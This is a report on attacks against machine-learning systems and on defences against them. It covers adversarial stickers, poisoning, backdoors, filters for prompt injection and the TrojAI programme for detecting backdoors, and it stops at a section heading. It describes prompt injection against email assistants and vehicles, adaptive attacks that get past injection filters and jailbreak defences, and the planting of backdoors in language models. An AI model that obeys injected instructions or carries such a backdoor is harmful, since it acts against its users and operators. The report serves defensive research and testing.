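# Defending AI systems against attack, and when that research is kept secret

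## How AI systems are attacked and who defends them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. It covers face recognition, malware filters, driver assistance, military surveillance and, more recently, chatbots and software agents. In the field's best-known experiment, described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle, out to 40 feet. A person sees a stop sign with some graffiti on it, but the image-recognition model labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in every photograph. It made the same error in 84.8% of the frames sampled from video that the team shot with a smartphone on a car driving towards the sign.

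The model was a classifier, a small neural network that took the pixels of a cropped photograph, computed a score for each of 17 common American road signs, and returned the label with the highest score. Training had adjusted its internal numbers, called weights, until it labelled 91% of test images correctly. This process can make a model rely on any pattern of pixels that helps separate one sign from another in the training photographs, including patterns that mean nothing to a person. Nothing in it ties the "stop" label to features a person would name, such as the octagon or the four letters. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks and defences published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives reliance on such "non-robust features" as a possible explanation for this type of failure, though the explanation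 is not settled.

Eykholt and colleagues knew the weights, so they could compute the sticker pattern instead of guessing at it. With the weights in hand, calculus gives for each pixel the direction of change that raises the score for "Speed Limit 45". But a pattern tuned to one photograph may fail as soon as the camera moves. They therefore looked for a single pattern, δ, that would work across many photographs x of the sign, and minimised this sum:

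λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ J( f(x + T(M·δ)), y* ) ]

The last term favours patterns that make the classifier, f, output y*, the label the attacker wants. J measures how far the classifier's output is from that label, and E averages the result over photographs taken at different distances and angles and in different light. T adjusts the pattern to match each viewpoint, and M is a mask that confines the changes to sticker-shaped areas on the sign. The first term keeps the pattern small, with λ setting how much that matters, and NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The team ran the search twice, first with the mask over the whole sign to find the spots where the classifier was most sensitive, then with the mask over those spots only.

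The result is well known, but the test conditions were limited. The researchers built the classifier themselves and never used it to control a car. They drove at no more than 20 miles per hour and cropped every image by hand before giving it to the classifier. With a looser, partly random crop, the average success rate fell to 70%.

### The families of attack

The stickers target one stage of a longer process. In a typical system, a sensor or another source delivers data, a store holds it, engineers train a model on it, the deployed model processes new inputs, and its output goes to a person or another machine. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. Six families of attack are relevant to this report.

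In an *evasion* attack, the attacker changes an input, such as an image or an object's appearance, so that a trained model makes a mistake. The textbook example is a stop sign altered so that a model misreads it, but criminals tend to use simpler methods. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a face-verification service that several US state agencies used for unemployment claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, including some with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. Researchers who studied a commercial detector of phishing pages found that attackers had evaded it by simply cropping, masking or blurring their images.

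*Poisoning* happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. In one recorded incident, somebody submitted many near-copies of a ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, which led VirusTotal, a threat-intelligence service, to mislabel that family. Alina Oprea, who co-wrote the taxonomy, said in a NIST announcement of January 2024 that controlling a few dozen training samples can be enough.

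A *backdoor*, or trojan, is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. In the first demonstration, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels on those images. The classifier learned to apply the attacker's label to any new image that contained the patch. Others have since used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. An attacker can also publish a model that already contains a backdoor, and some backdoors survive further training by the people who download the model.

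*Model extraction* means sending a model many queries and using the answers to work out its design or build a substitute that behaves like it. Researchers first did this to several commercial online services. More recently, they recovered part of the internal structure of large language models that they could only query. The copy is often only a step towards other attacks, because the attacker can study it for as long as they like.

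*Recovery of training data*, or inversion, uses a model's outputs to reconstruct the data it was trained on. Given the opening words of a passage containing personal details, some language models will complete it with real email addresses and phone numbers from their training text. Terminology varies, and *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Bastian, 2022), a US Army Cyber Institute briefing, also uses "model inversion" for extraction.

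*Prompt injection* consists of instructions hidden in material that a language model reads, which it then follows. The weakness is that such a model receives its orders and its data through the same channel. An email assistant, for instance, may process a message that contains an order to forward the user's mail to a stranger, and do so. (NIST's taxonomy also has a direct form, in which the user types the hostile instructions, often to get round a model's restrictions.)

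In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used printed signs in plain language for prompt injection against vehicles and drones that depend on models handling both images and text. A sign reading "Proceed" failed to make a driving model move past pedestrians who were crossing the street, but the same word in slightly different colours succeeded. Tuning the signs' wording, colour, font, size and position produced success rates of up to 81.8% against the driving model and 87% or more on a real robotic vehicle. Any passer-by could read these signs, unlike the stickers of 2017, whose effect depended on patterns that people ignore.

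| Attack | Where it enters the chain | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Sensor, or input to the deployed model | The input, or an object in front of the sensor |
| Poisoning | Data store, training | Part of the training data |
| Backdoor | Data store or training, then the sensor | Training data or the model itself, and later an input with the trigger |
| Model extraction | Deployed model, through its output | Queries |
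| Recovery of training data | Deployed model, through its output | Queries |
| Prompt injection | Input to the deployed model | A page, message or sign that the model will process |

The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a report to the Air Force on testing AI, uses the broader term "AI corruption". The committee behind the report defined it as "deliberate or unintentional manipulation of the data, hardware, or software" of a system that makes its results missing, wrong or misleading, denies or degrades its use, or exposes hidden information from its training or configuration. This definition covers accidents, such as fog on a lens, while NIST's taxonomy does not. The committee judged that an adversary who breaks into the surrounding software and networks by ordinary hacking may be an even larger risk than the new attacks on AI.

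### What the attacker can see

How practical an attack is depends heavily on the attacker's access to the model. With *white-box* access, the attacker knows the model's inner workings, as Eykholt's team did. With *black-box* access, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. In *grey-box* cases, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its weights. In Bastian's military equivalents, an adversary who steals the code has white-box access, and one who captures a hardened device with the model sealed inside has black-box access. He adds a "hidden box", where the adversary cannot query the model and has to guess at it from the other side's surveillance tactics.

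Attacks are harder with less access to a model, but still possible. An attacker who can query the model may find a working evasion by trial and error, which typically takes fewer than 1,000 queries with recent methods, according to Vassilev and colleagues. An attacker who can't query it may build a stand-in model, attack that, and hope the same attack works on the target. The tendency of attacks to carry over between models is called transferability. Bastian describes a test of it on face recognition, using 100,000 pairs of images. The transferred attacks substantially reduced the target's performance, even though the two models had different designs and had learned from separate parts of one photograph collection.

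The National Academies committee found that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems, given the protections around them, but that some could still get through because of transferability. Road signs offer some of the best public evidence on how often that happens. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system, carried out in black-box mode. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published methods for hiding signs on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and method, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

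Part of the reason is a memory outside the recognition model. Once these cars have detected a sign, they commonly remember it until they have passed it, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed every time the car could detect it. If a car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign, stickers that hide it 90% of the time will keep it hidden all 20 times only about 12% of the time. The memory helps an attacker who uses a fake sign, because a single detection is enough. Over the same 20 chances, a fake that the model detects only 10% of the time has an 88% chance of being detected at least once. Wang and colleagues found the same asymmetry, and when they allowed for the memory, some attacks with reported success rates of 50% to 90% succeeded 6.6% of the time or less, even with white-box access.

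A later test with fake signs fits that pattern. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports an overall success rate of 97% against the systems of two leading car brands, whose displays showed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing warning as the cars drove past. So laboratory success rates are a poor guide to how well an attack will work on a complete system, and can be too high or too low. Averages can also hide the risk to a particular car, since the two combinations that worked for Wang's team worked every time.

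### Red teams and blue teams

Organisations that take these attacks seriously divide the work between a *red team*, which attacks a system to test it, and a *blue team*, which runs, defends and repairs it. The National Academies committee wanted Air Force red teams to rehearse two situations. In one, the adversary never gets into the network and relies on camouflage, concealment and denial to mislead the model or spoil its training data. In the other, the adversary tries to break in first and then chooses from the full range of attacks.

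The blue team has four jobs. It detects attacks, for example by comparing a model's outputs with preset operating limits or by flagging unusual inputs. It hardens the model beforehand by cleaning the training data or by training on attacked examples with the correct labels. Bastian gives figures for a tool that helps military analysts follow propaganda. An attacker might try to mislead the tool by inserting spaces or substituting look-alike characters. Checks such as spelling correction reduced the attacks by 74%, and training on distorted text reduced them by 83%. Some attacks will still succeed, so the team also contains the damage, for example by separating networks or by denying the model the authority to take sensitive actions alone. Finally, the team handles recovery, which may mean tracing the poisoned data to its source and retraining the model.

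None of these measures fully solves the problem. The machine-learning methods in wide use lack the proofs of security under stated conditions that modern cryptography often has, so the main evidence for most defences is that they seem to work. Apostol Vassilev said in the NIST announcement that people who claim the theoretical problems are solved "are selling snake oil".

Most of this research is public; NIST's taxonomy counts more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024. The question of secrecy comes from the 2023 report to the Air Force, in which the National Academies committee called for research on blue teaming and on counter-AI, meaning techniques for defeating or degrading an AI system. The committee wrote that the Air Force should keep this work "at appropriate levels of classification" because an adversary's systems may be open to similar attacks. The committee gave the point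 one sentence and did not specify the levels.

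## Detecting manipulated inputs

A blue team can first try to catch a manipulated input before anyone acts on the model's answer. The model's output gives little sign of manipulation. An image classifier has to pick one of the labels it learned, whatever the picture shows, and the National Academies committee concluded that AI models cannot robustly recognise data unlike their training data. Defenders therefore add a detector, a separate check that computes a score from each input and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The system can then refuse to answer, call a person or, if it is an autonomous drone, fly back to base.

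Two rates describe a detector's performance: the share of attacks it flags and the share of legitimate inputs it wrongly flags. Moving the threshold improves one rate and worsens the other. A detector that catches nearly every attack by people unaware of it may catch almost none by people who know about it, so the most informative tests use *adaptive* attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

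### Comparing answers on a simplified copy

Many evasion attacks on images make tiny changes to a lot of pixels or large changes to a few. Ordinary image clean-up removes much of either. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, turned this into a detector that runs the same classifier on the original image and on simplified copies of it. One copy has fewer colour levels, in the extreme case only black and white. Another is slightly smoothed, with each pixel replaced by the median of its neighbourhood. Every run produces a list of probabilities, one per label, and the detector adds up the differences between the lists:

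score = Σ | pᵢ(original) − pᵢ(simplified copy) |

When there are several copies, the detector uses the largest score. A score is 0 if the classifier's answers are identical and 2 if it is completely sure of two different labels. Legitimate images mostly score near 0 and successful attacks near 2. The team needed only legitimate images to set the threshold, and chose a value that no more than 5% of them exceeded.

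Xu and colleagues tested the method on three standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs of ten kinds of object) and ImageNet (larger photographs). Across eleven published attack methods, the best versions caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. False-alarm rates were 4%, 5% and 8%. One of the oldest and crudest methods was among the hardest to catch, with detection rates of 21% on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet. They suspected that crude attacks make larger changes, which survive the simplification.

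None of those attacks was designed to evade the detector. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) designed one that was, by searching for images that get the same wrong label before and after simplification. It succeeded on every image they tried from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 the changes were too small to see, and the detector rated the manipulated images as more normal on average than the untouched photographs, with a score of 0.168 against 0.225.

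Xu and colleagues responded with a better digit classifier and a threshold about a hundred times stricter. The same attack then succeeded 68% of the time, or only 1% if no pixel could change by more than 30% of its range. Varying the simplification at random cut the 68% success rate to 17%, but an attacker who prepared for several variants at once raised it to 47%. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, a 2018 reply, reports that existing attacks with stronger settings evaded the combined detector with minimal visible distortion.

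### Measuring distance from normal activations

A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Activations in the later layers reflect what the image shows more than individual pixels, so photographs of trucks tend to produce similar activations. The network may label a manipulated image "truck" even though its activations are unlike those of any photograph of a real truck.

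To exploit this, the defender needs access to the model's internals and a stock of legitimate images for comparison. In one version, kernel density estimation, the score of an input x with the label t is

K(x) = (1/n) Σ exp( −‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ² )

Here h gives the activations of the last hidden layer, s ranges over the n training images with label t, and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. A training image close to x adds almost 1 to the sum, and a distant one adds almost nothing. When K is low, x has few neighbours among the training images with its label, so the detector flags x.

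Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found that this detector worked on MNIST against an attacker unaware of it. It failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of manipulated images had a higher K than the photographs they came from. Even on MNIST, an attacker who knew about the detector could search for an image with both the wrong label and a high K. This increased the average change to the image, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and manipulated pixel values, from 2.05 to 3.81, which is enough for people to start noticing. The attacker did not need the defender's data, because a separate sample about a twentieth of the size of the training set worked equally well.

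A related detector, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), replaces the stock of images with a summary. For each label it keeps the average activations, μ. A single covariance matrix, Σ, shared by all labels, records how much the activations vary around those averages and which of them vary together. The score is the Mahalanobis distance:

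M(x) = (h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)

Dividing by the normal variation makes a deviation count more in directions where real images with the same label differ less. The detector flags an image when M is large. Its developers tested it with white-box access by generating images with the smallest possible M, and reported that it held up. But these were "garbage images". The search did not have to start from a real photograph and stay close to it, as an evasion attack usually does, so the test provides little evidence about how the detector handles such attacks.

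Detectors of this type also take a lot of work to maintain. *GraphRectify* (2026) notes that a detector built on a model's activations is tied to that model, so a team that replaces the model has to rebuild or adapt the detector. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) at least removes the need for an external set of reference images. Its detector looks for inconsistencies between layers by measuring how much a single input's activations change from one layer to the next.

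A detector that learns what is normal has a further weakness if it keeps learning after deployment. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020), written for a working group of US defence and intelligence organisations, describes "boiling frog" attacks on network monitors. The attacker makes the traffic slightly more unusual each week, never by enough to set off an alarm, until the monitor classifies the real attack as normal. The paper adds that most defences developed for images and spam have had limited success in network defence.

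### Finding and masking patches

A sticker or patch attack changes only a small area of the picture, but can change it as much as the attacker likes. The defender can therefore look for a region with too much influence on the label, either by computing how strongly the label depends on each pixel, with the same calculus that the attacker uses, or by covering one part of the picture after another and recording how the scores change. A picture of a truck is normally still labelled "truck" when a grey square hides one wheel. If covering one small area changes the label from "speed limit" back to "stop", that area is suspicious, and the system can mask it and label the picture again. SentiNet, a detector introduced by Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino in 2020, also copies the suspicious area onto other pictures. If their labels all change to the same one, the area is probably an attack.

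This relies on the manipulation covering a small area and dominating the model's output. Eykholt's stop sign carried several separate stickers, and covering one of them might leave the wrong label in place. An attacker who knows how the defender searches can also include that search in the optimisation and spread the manipulation's influence over a larger area. Some legitimate objects also look like patches. The digits on a speed-limit sign take up a small area and decide the label, so a system that masks them removes the information needed to classify the sign. Printed prompt injections are even harder to handle, because streets normally contain signs with words on them.

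### Watching for someone probing the model

An attacker with black-box access often needs many attempts, most of them slight variations on one input. The operator of an online model can look for this pattern with a query monitor. The monitor reduces each input to a short fingerprint, designed to be similar for similar inputs, and compares it with recent ones from the same account. Too many close matches raise an alarm, and the operator can then block the account, slow it down or give it less detailed answers.

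Failed attacks matter here as much as successful ones. A malware author needs only one file that gets past the classifier, but as Xu and colleagues note, the operator has a better chance of stopping the attacker if it can also detect the failed attempts along the way. Their MNIST detector flagged 20% of failed attacks and 4% of legitimate images. That makes it a poor test of a single query, but over 100 queries an attacker who keeps failing would set off about 20 alarms and an honest user about 4. If the alarms were independent, blocking any account with 12 or more would stop nearly 99% of such attackers and block about 1 honest user in 1,500.

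Near-copies of one image tend to pass or fail together, so real alarms are not independent and the gain in practice would be smaller. Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts, or alter each query enough to change its fingerprint. Some honest users look suspicious, for example when they upload successive frames of a video. The most serious gap is transferability, because someone can perfect an attack on a stand-in model and send only the finished input, which leaves the monitor nothing to detect. The monitor also has nothing to detect when an adversary repaints a vehicle and waits to see whether it draws fire.

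### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is an attack, and that a detector catches 95% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Both figures are better than feature squeezing achieved on colour photographs, even against attackers who ignored it. A million inputs then contain 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 95. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 legitimate inputs, which makes 9,999 false alarms. So 95 of 10,094 alarms are real, or 0.94%. In general, the share of real alarms is

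p·d / ( p·d + (1 − p)·f )

where p is the share of attacks among all inputs, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate.

Even if the detector caught every attack, only 0.99% of alarms would be real. To make half of them real, the defender would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 1 in 10,500, and the detector would then miss more attacks. When Xu and colleagues cut false alarms on MNIST from 4% to 0.4%, the detection rate fell from 98% to 79%. On CIFAR-10, cutting them from 4.9% to 1.3% lowered the detection rate from 85% to 62%.

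This is a serious problem for the people who receive the alarms. A camera that records 30 frames per second produces a million frames in a little over nine hours. If an analyst spent five minutes on each alarm, the 10,094 alarms would take about 840 hours. Successive frames resemble each other, so many alarms would come in bursts, which helps somewhat. Analysts in that position soon learn to dismiss alarms without reading them. An attacker can encourage this, and Shipp and colleagues list attacks meant only to provoke false positives until a system is no longer usable.

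The automatic response to an alarm therefore has to cause little disruption and be easy to reverse, such as taking another photograph, checking a second sensor or holding back an email for a few minutes. People should review the few alarms where a mistake would have serious consequences, or where one source has set off several. A detector that shuts down a vehicle or blocks a weapon at each alarm is much harder to justify, unless its false-alarm rate is far below 1%.

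A second detector could reduce false alarms if operators acted only when both detectors raised an alarm. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent, operators would see about 190 alarms per million inputs, 90 of them real. The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because a blurred or unusual photograph may well set off both. Warren He and colleagues tested whether attacks could evade three detectors when an alarm from any one was enough to flag an image. Attacks built to beat one detector also beat another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair. Beating all three at once required changes only 60% larger than attacking an undefended model, and the changes were still invisible.

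The share of inputs that are attacks also changes. If 1 input in 100 were an attack, 49% of the alarms from the detector in the example would be real. A check that wastes people's time in peacetime may therefore be worth having on the first day of a war. Operators who can change the threshold quickly are better off, although the adversary decides when the war starts.

### Ten detectors and a theorem

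In 2017 detection seemed promising because most attempts to make classifiers label manipulated images correctly had failed, and recognising that an image had been manipulated looked easier. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven recent papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first attacker did not know that there was a detector. The second knew the type of detector and how its developers had trained it, but had neither the finished detector nor the same training data. The third had white-box access to the detector.

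Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their developers believed, even against the attacker who knew nothing, simply because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One detector, which monitored the classifier's inner layers, had caught 99% of simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81%, with false alarms on 28% of legitimate images. Another relied on a statistical difference between legitimate and attacked images that came from the blank margins of MNIST digits, where attacks left faint marks. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such margins.

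The attacker with full knowledge defeated all ten detectors by treating the classifier and the detector as one system and searching for an image that would fool both. Five detectors made this no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple data. Such a search can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence, and the failure may then be mistaken for evidence of security. One detector ran the classifier about 30 times with random parts switched off and measured how much the answers varied. It caught 60% of Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attacks, but they traced this to how they had set up the search, changed it, and got past the detector.

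Keeping a detector's parameters secret helped little. For one of the ten detectors, the attacker trained their own copy on separate data and made inputs that fooled the copy. Those inputs fooled the real system 98% of the time, the same rate as without the detector, with changes only 4% larger.

After these ten separate failures, an eleventh idea might still have worked. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gave a more general reason to doubt detection. A detector is robust at distance d for an image if it accepts and correctly labels the original, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance d. The paper proves that anyone with such a detector can use it to build a classifier that is robust at distance d/2, meaning that it correctly labels every version within that distance without rejecting any.

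The construction first runs the detector on a possibly altered image. If the detector accepts the image, the construction uses that image's label. Otherwise, it searches all images within distance d/2 for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker has moved an image by at most d/2. The search must find an image that the detector accepts, because the original is one and lies within d/2. The image it finds is at most d/2 from the altered image, which is at most d/2 from the original, so it is at most d from the original. Within that distance the detector never accepts an image with a wrong label, so the label is right. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

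The classifier is impractical because nobody knows how to search all the images near a given one efficiently when the detector is a neural network. Tramèr mainly uses the theorem to test whether a detector's published results are plausible. If they imply a classifier far better than any yet built, either the developers have made a major discovery and not reported it, or the results are wrong. He applied this test to 14 published detectors, and 12 failed. One of the 12 had a reported robust accuracy of 75% at a distance of 2.9 on CIFAR-10. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. The Mahalanobis detector also failed, because its results implied a classifier with 81% robust accuracy where the best known reached 59%.

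The theorem allows for good detectors. People recognise slightly altered pictures without difficulty, so robust classifiers presumably can exist, and then so can robust detectors. The theorem also allows for a fast detector whose matching classifier is impractically slow. Tramèr doubts that this possibility helps much, because robust classifiers currently seem to be limited by training data and not computing power, but he presents this as a judgement. Detection still has the advantage of covering changes twice as large. Published figures for defences with mathematical guarantees closely fit this factor of two. The best guaranteed classifier had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by 4 brightness steps out of 255, and a guaranteed detector had 37% at 8 steps.

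The theorem is also limited in scope. Its proof needs a proper measure of distance, in which going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B. The usual measure of a patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, lacks this property, so the theorem doesn't apply to patch detectors. It also doesn't cover query monitors, which judge a whole series of inputs. Finally, the theorem concerns the worst case, so a detector that fails the test may still stop attackers who don't know about the detector.

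In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second network, the verifier, on attacks designed to fool both it and the classifier. Under direct attack, the verifier did substantially better than older detectors based on confidence or activations, including against types of attack it had not been trained on. They also used the typical activation patterns of real and manipulated images to generate harder training examples. When they tested the components separately, most of the improvement came from training against adaptive attacks, while the activation patterns mainly helped accuracy on clean images. Their tests limited how much each pixel could change, so the results do not show how well the verifier would detect stickers.

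### Screening text for hidden instructions

In prompt injection, the manipulated input is ordinary language. A typical filter is a small language model that reads an email, web page or document before the main model does and estimates the probability that it contains an attack. If the probability is above a threshold, the system withholds the text or returns a standard refusal. Developers train these filters on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks. However, the words alone may not show whether a text is an attack. "Please forward this to the accounts department" is a normal request from a manager, but an attack if a stranger has planted it in an invoice.

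*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) includes the most thorough test of these filters so far, in a study of 12 defences for language models. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, found attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

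For the filters they used AgentDojo, a simulated office in which an assistant with access to email, messages and travel bookings carries out a user's tasks. Some of the material it reads contains an order from an attacker. The benchmark comes with a fixed attack text. Nasr and colleagues added an automated attacker, a language model that proposed a text, saw how the assistant responded and how the filter scored it, and tried again, up to 800 times. The results for one assistant, based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were as follows:

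| Filter | User tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

With PIGuard in place, the fixed attack never succeeded, but the adaptive attack succeeded 71% of the time. PIGuard is still the strongest filter in the table, though its false alarms cut the number of legitimate tasks the assistant completed by about half. The results also depended on the model. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even without a filter, while the adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time without a filter and 49% with PIGuard.

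Real attackers may not be able to see a filter's score. The team also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, in which the attackers could watch the assistant work but did not know which defence, if any, was in use. They beat all 40 challenges. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated attacker tried, the participants together succeeded in every one and the automated attacker in 69%. The gap is partly due to the number of participants, since only one of them had to succeed for a scenario to count as lost. The best person to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75%.

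Defences against jailbreaks, where the users themselves try to get round a model's restrictions, did no better. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against an optimised protective instruction and 100% of the time against a model trained to resist jailbreaks. The study left out designs that fix an assistant's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks could not succeed against them in most of its scenarios.

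The exact rates will not carry over to newer assistants, which may resist better but will also face better automated attackers. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power to test whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. The effort matters to an operator, because a filter that raises the typical number of tries from 13 to 46 gives a query monitor three times as many failures to detect. The team still considers filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, although the adaptive attacks also got through combinations of filters.

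One of the 12 defences, MELON, depends on keeping part of its method secret from the attacker. It runs the assistant twice, once with the user's request and once with a hidden, harmless request to summarise the same material. If the assistant takes the same action both times, such as sending an email, the instruction probably came from the material and not from the user, so MELON raises an alarm. Against an assistant based on Meta's Llama 3.3, an automated attacker succeeded 95% of the time when it had a full description of the defence, and still succeeded 76% of the time when it knew nothing about the method.

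## Finding and removing backdoors in trained models

An organisation that buys or downloads a model normally checks it on test examples with known answers. This check misses a backdoor, because the model gives ordinary answers unless the trigger appears, and the attacker chooses a trigger that test examples are unlikely to contain. For example, a model that mislabels stop signs only when they carry a small yellow square will score as well as a clean one on photographs without yellow squares.

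The buyer can't try every possible trigger either. BERT, a language model from 2018, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. These form about 28 trillion three-token sequences, and testing them all at 1,000 per second would take 900 years. In an image, a black and white patch of 8 by 8 pixels has 18 quintillion possible patterns. The buyer also doesn't know which wrong answer to look for, or whether the trigger works only on certain inputs.

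Planting a backdoor takes much less effort than finding or removing one. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison. If the documents averaged 1,000 tokens, 250 of them would make up about 0.0001% of the largest training set. The team saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. The largest model tested was small by current standards, so applying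 the result to the leading models is an extrapolation, but the trend gives no reason to think that size protects them.

Tracing the source of training data may catch some poisoned documents, but a buyer who receives only the finished model has to examine the model itself.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop ways of detecting backdoors in trained models, and extended it in 2022 to cover removing them. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) assume that the buyer has the weights of a model somebody else trained but knows little or nothing about its training data.

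Contracted research teams wrote detectors, programs that take a model and return the probability that it contains a backdoor. To test the detectors, NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models, about half with backdoors, ranging from tiny malware filters to language models with 9 billion parameters. In each round NIST published some of the models with the answers and kept others hidden. A team submitted its detector as a sealed software package, and NIST ran it on the hidden models in a virtual machine without a network connection and sent back the scores. The researchers therefore could not examine the hidden models by hand or intervene when their software had problems. They might still have learned something about the test set through repeated submissions, so NIST kept a second hidden set in reserve. In an image-recognition round that the evaluators checked, detectors often did better on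 the published models than on the hidden ones, but about equally well on the two hidden sets.

The early triggers were coloured polygons on traffic signs. Later ones worked only on one type of sign, in one position or in one colour, and some were filters that tinted the whole picture. One backdoored object-detection model missed a zebra that had a patch on it but still found the rest of the herd. A backdoored language model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised an invented product, often a new one that fitted the question.

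The programme's main measure became *ROC-AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The measure involves no threshold, so a buyer cannot tell from it how many false alarms to expect. As with manipulated inputs, most alarms could be false, because backdoors are presumably much rarer in practice than in TrojAI's tests. Reese and colleagues report that the programme's methods, when tried on models from public repositories, have not revealed any coordinated attack on widely deployed systems.

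### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis looks for backdoors in a model's weights without running the model. The analyst starts with a collection of models, often a few hundred, already known to be clean or backdoored. For each layer of each model, the analyst computes statistics such as the smallest and largest weight, the average, the spread and the singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. The analyst then trains a simple classifier to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones using these statistics. To check a new model, the analyst computes the same statistics and runs the classifier on them.

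A method from the University of California, San Diego, looks for backdoors in the weights of a network's last layer, where each label has its own row. If a trigger works on any input, the network has to give the attacker's label to inputs that otherwise have little in common, which tends to give that label's row an unusually large positive total. The method checks for such a row with Dixon's Q test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the values. For example, if the totals for five labels are 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4 and 5.9, the gap is 3.5 and the range is 3.9, so Q is 0.90. This is above 0.71, the usual cut-off for five values at 95% confidence, so the fifth label is suspicious.

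Comparing individual weights across models is harder because the neurons in a layer have no fixed order. Two networks can compute the same thing with their neurons shuffled, so the 500th weight in one may not correspond to the 500th in the other. Sorting each block of weights by size before the comparison avoids this problem but discards their positions. For networks trained from random starting weights, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic signs. Sorting hurt detection where models had started from pre-trained weights and their neurons already lined up, and with one network design the ROC-AUC fell from 1.0 to 0.80.

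Weight analysis is fast, and one team's software processed all the models in less than an hour in six of the seven rounds for which it reported times. But accuracy fell when the team increased the size of the model and kept the data and trigger the same. A large network has more weights than a simple task requires, so a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes that are hard to distinguish from normal variation. Accuracy may also have fallen because larger models yield more summary figures, so the classifier needs more examples to learn from. Examples are scarce for language models, and TrojAI's first round with large language models had only 12 published models.

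### Reconstructing the trigger

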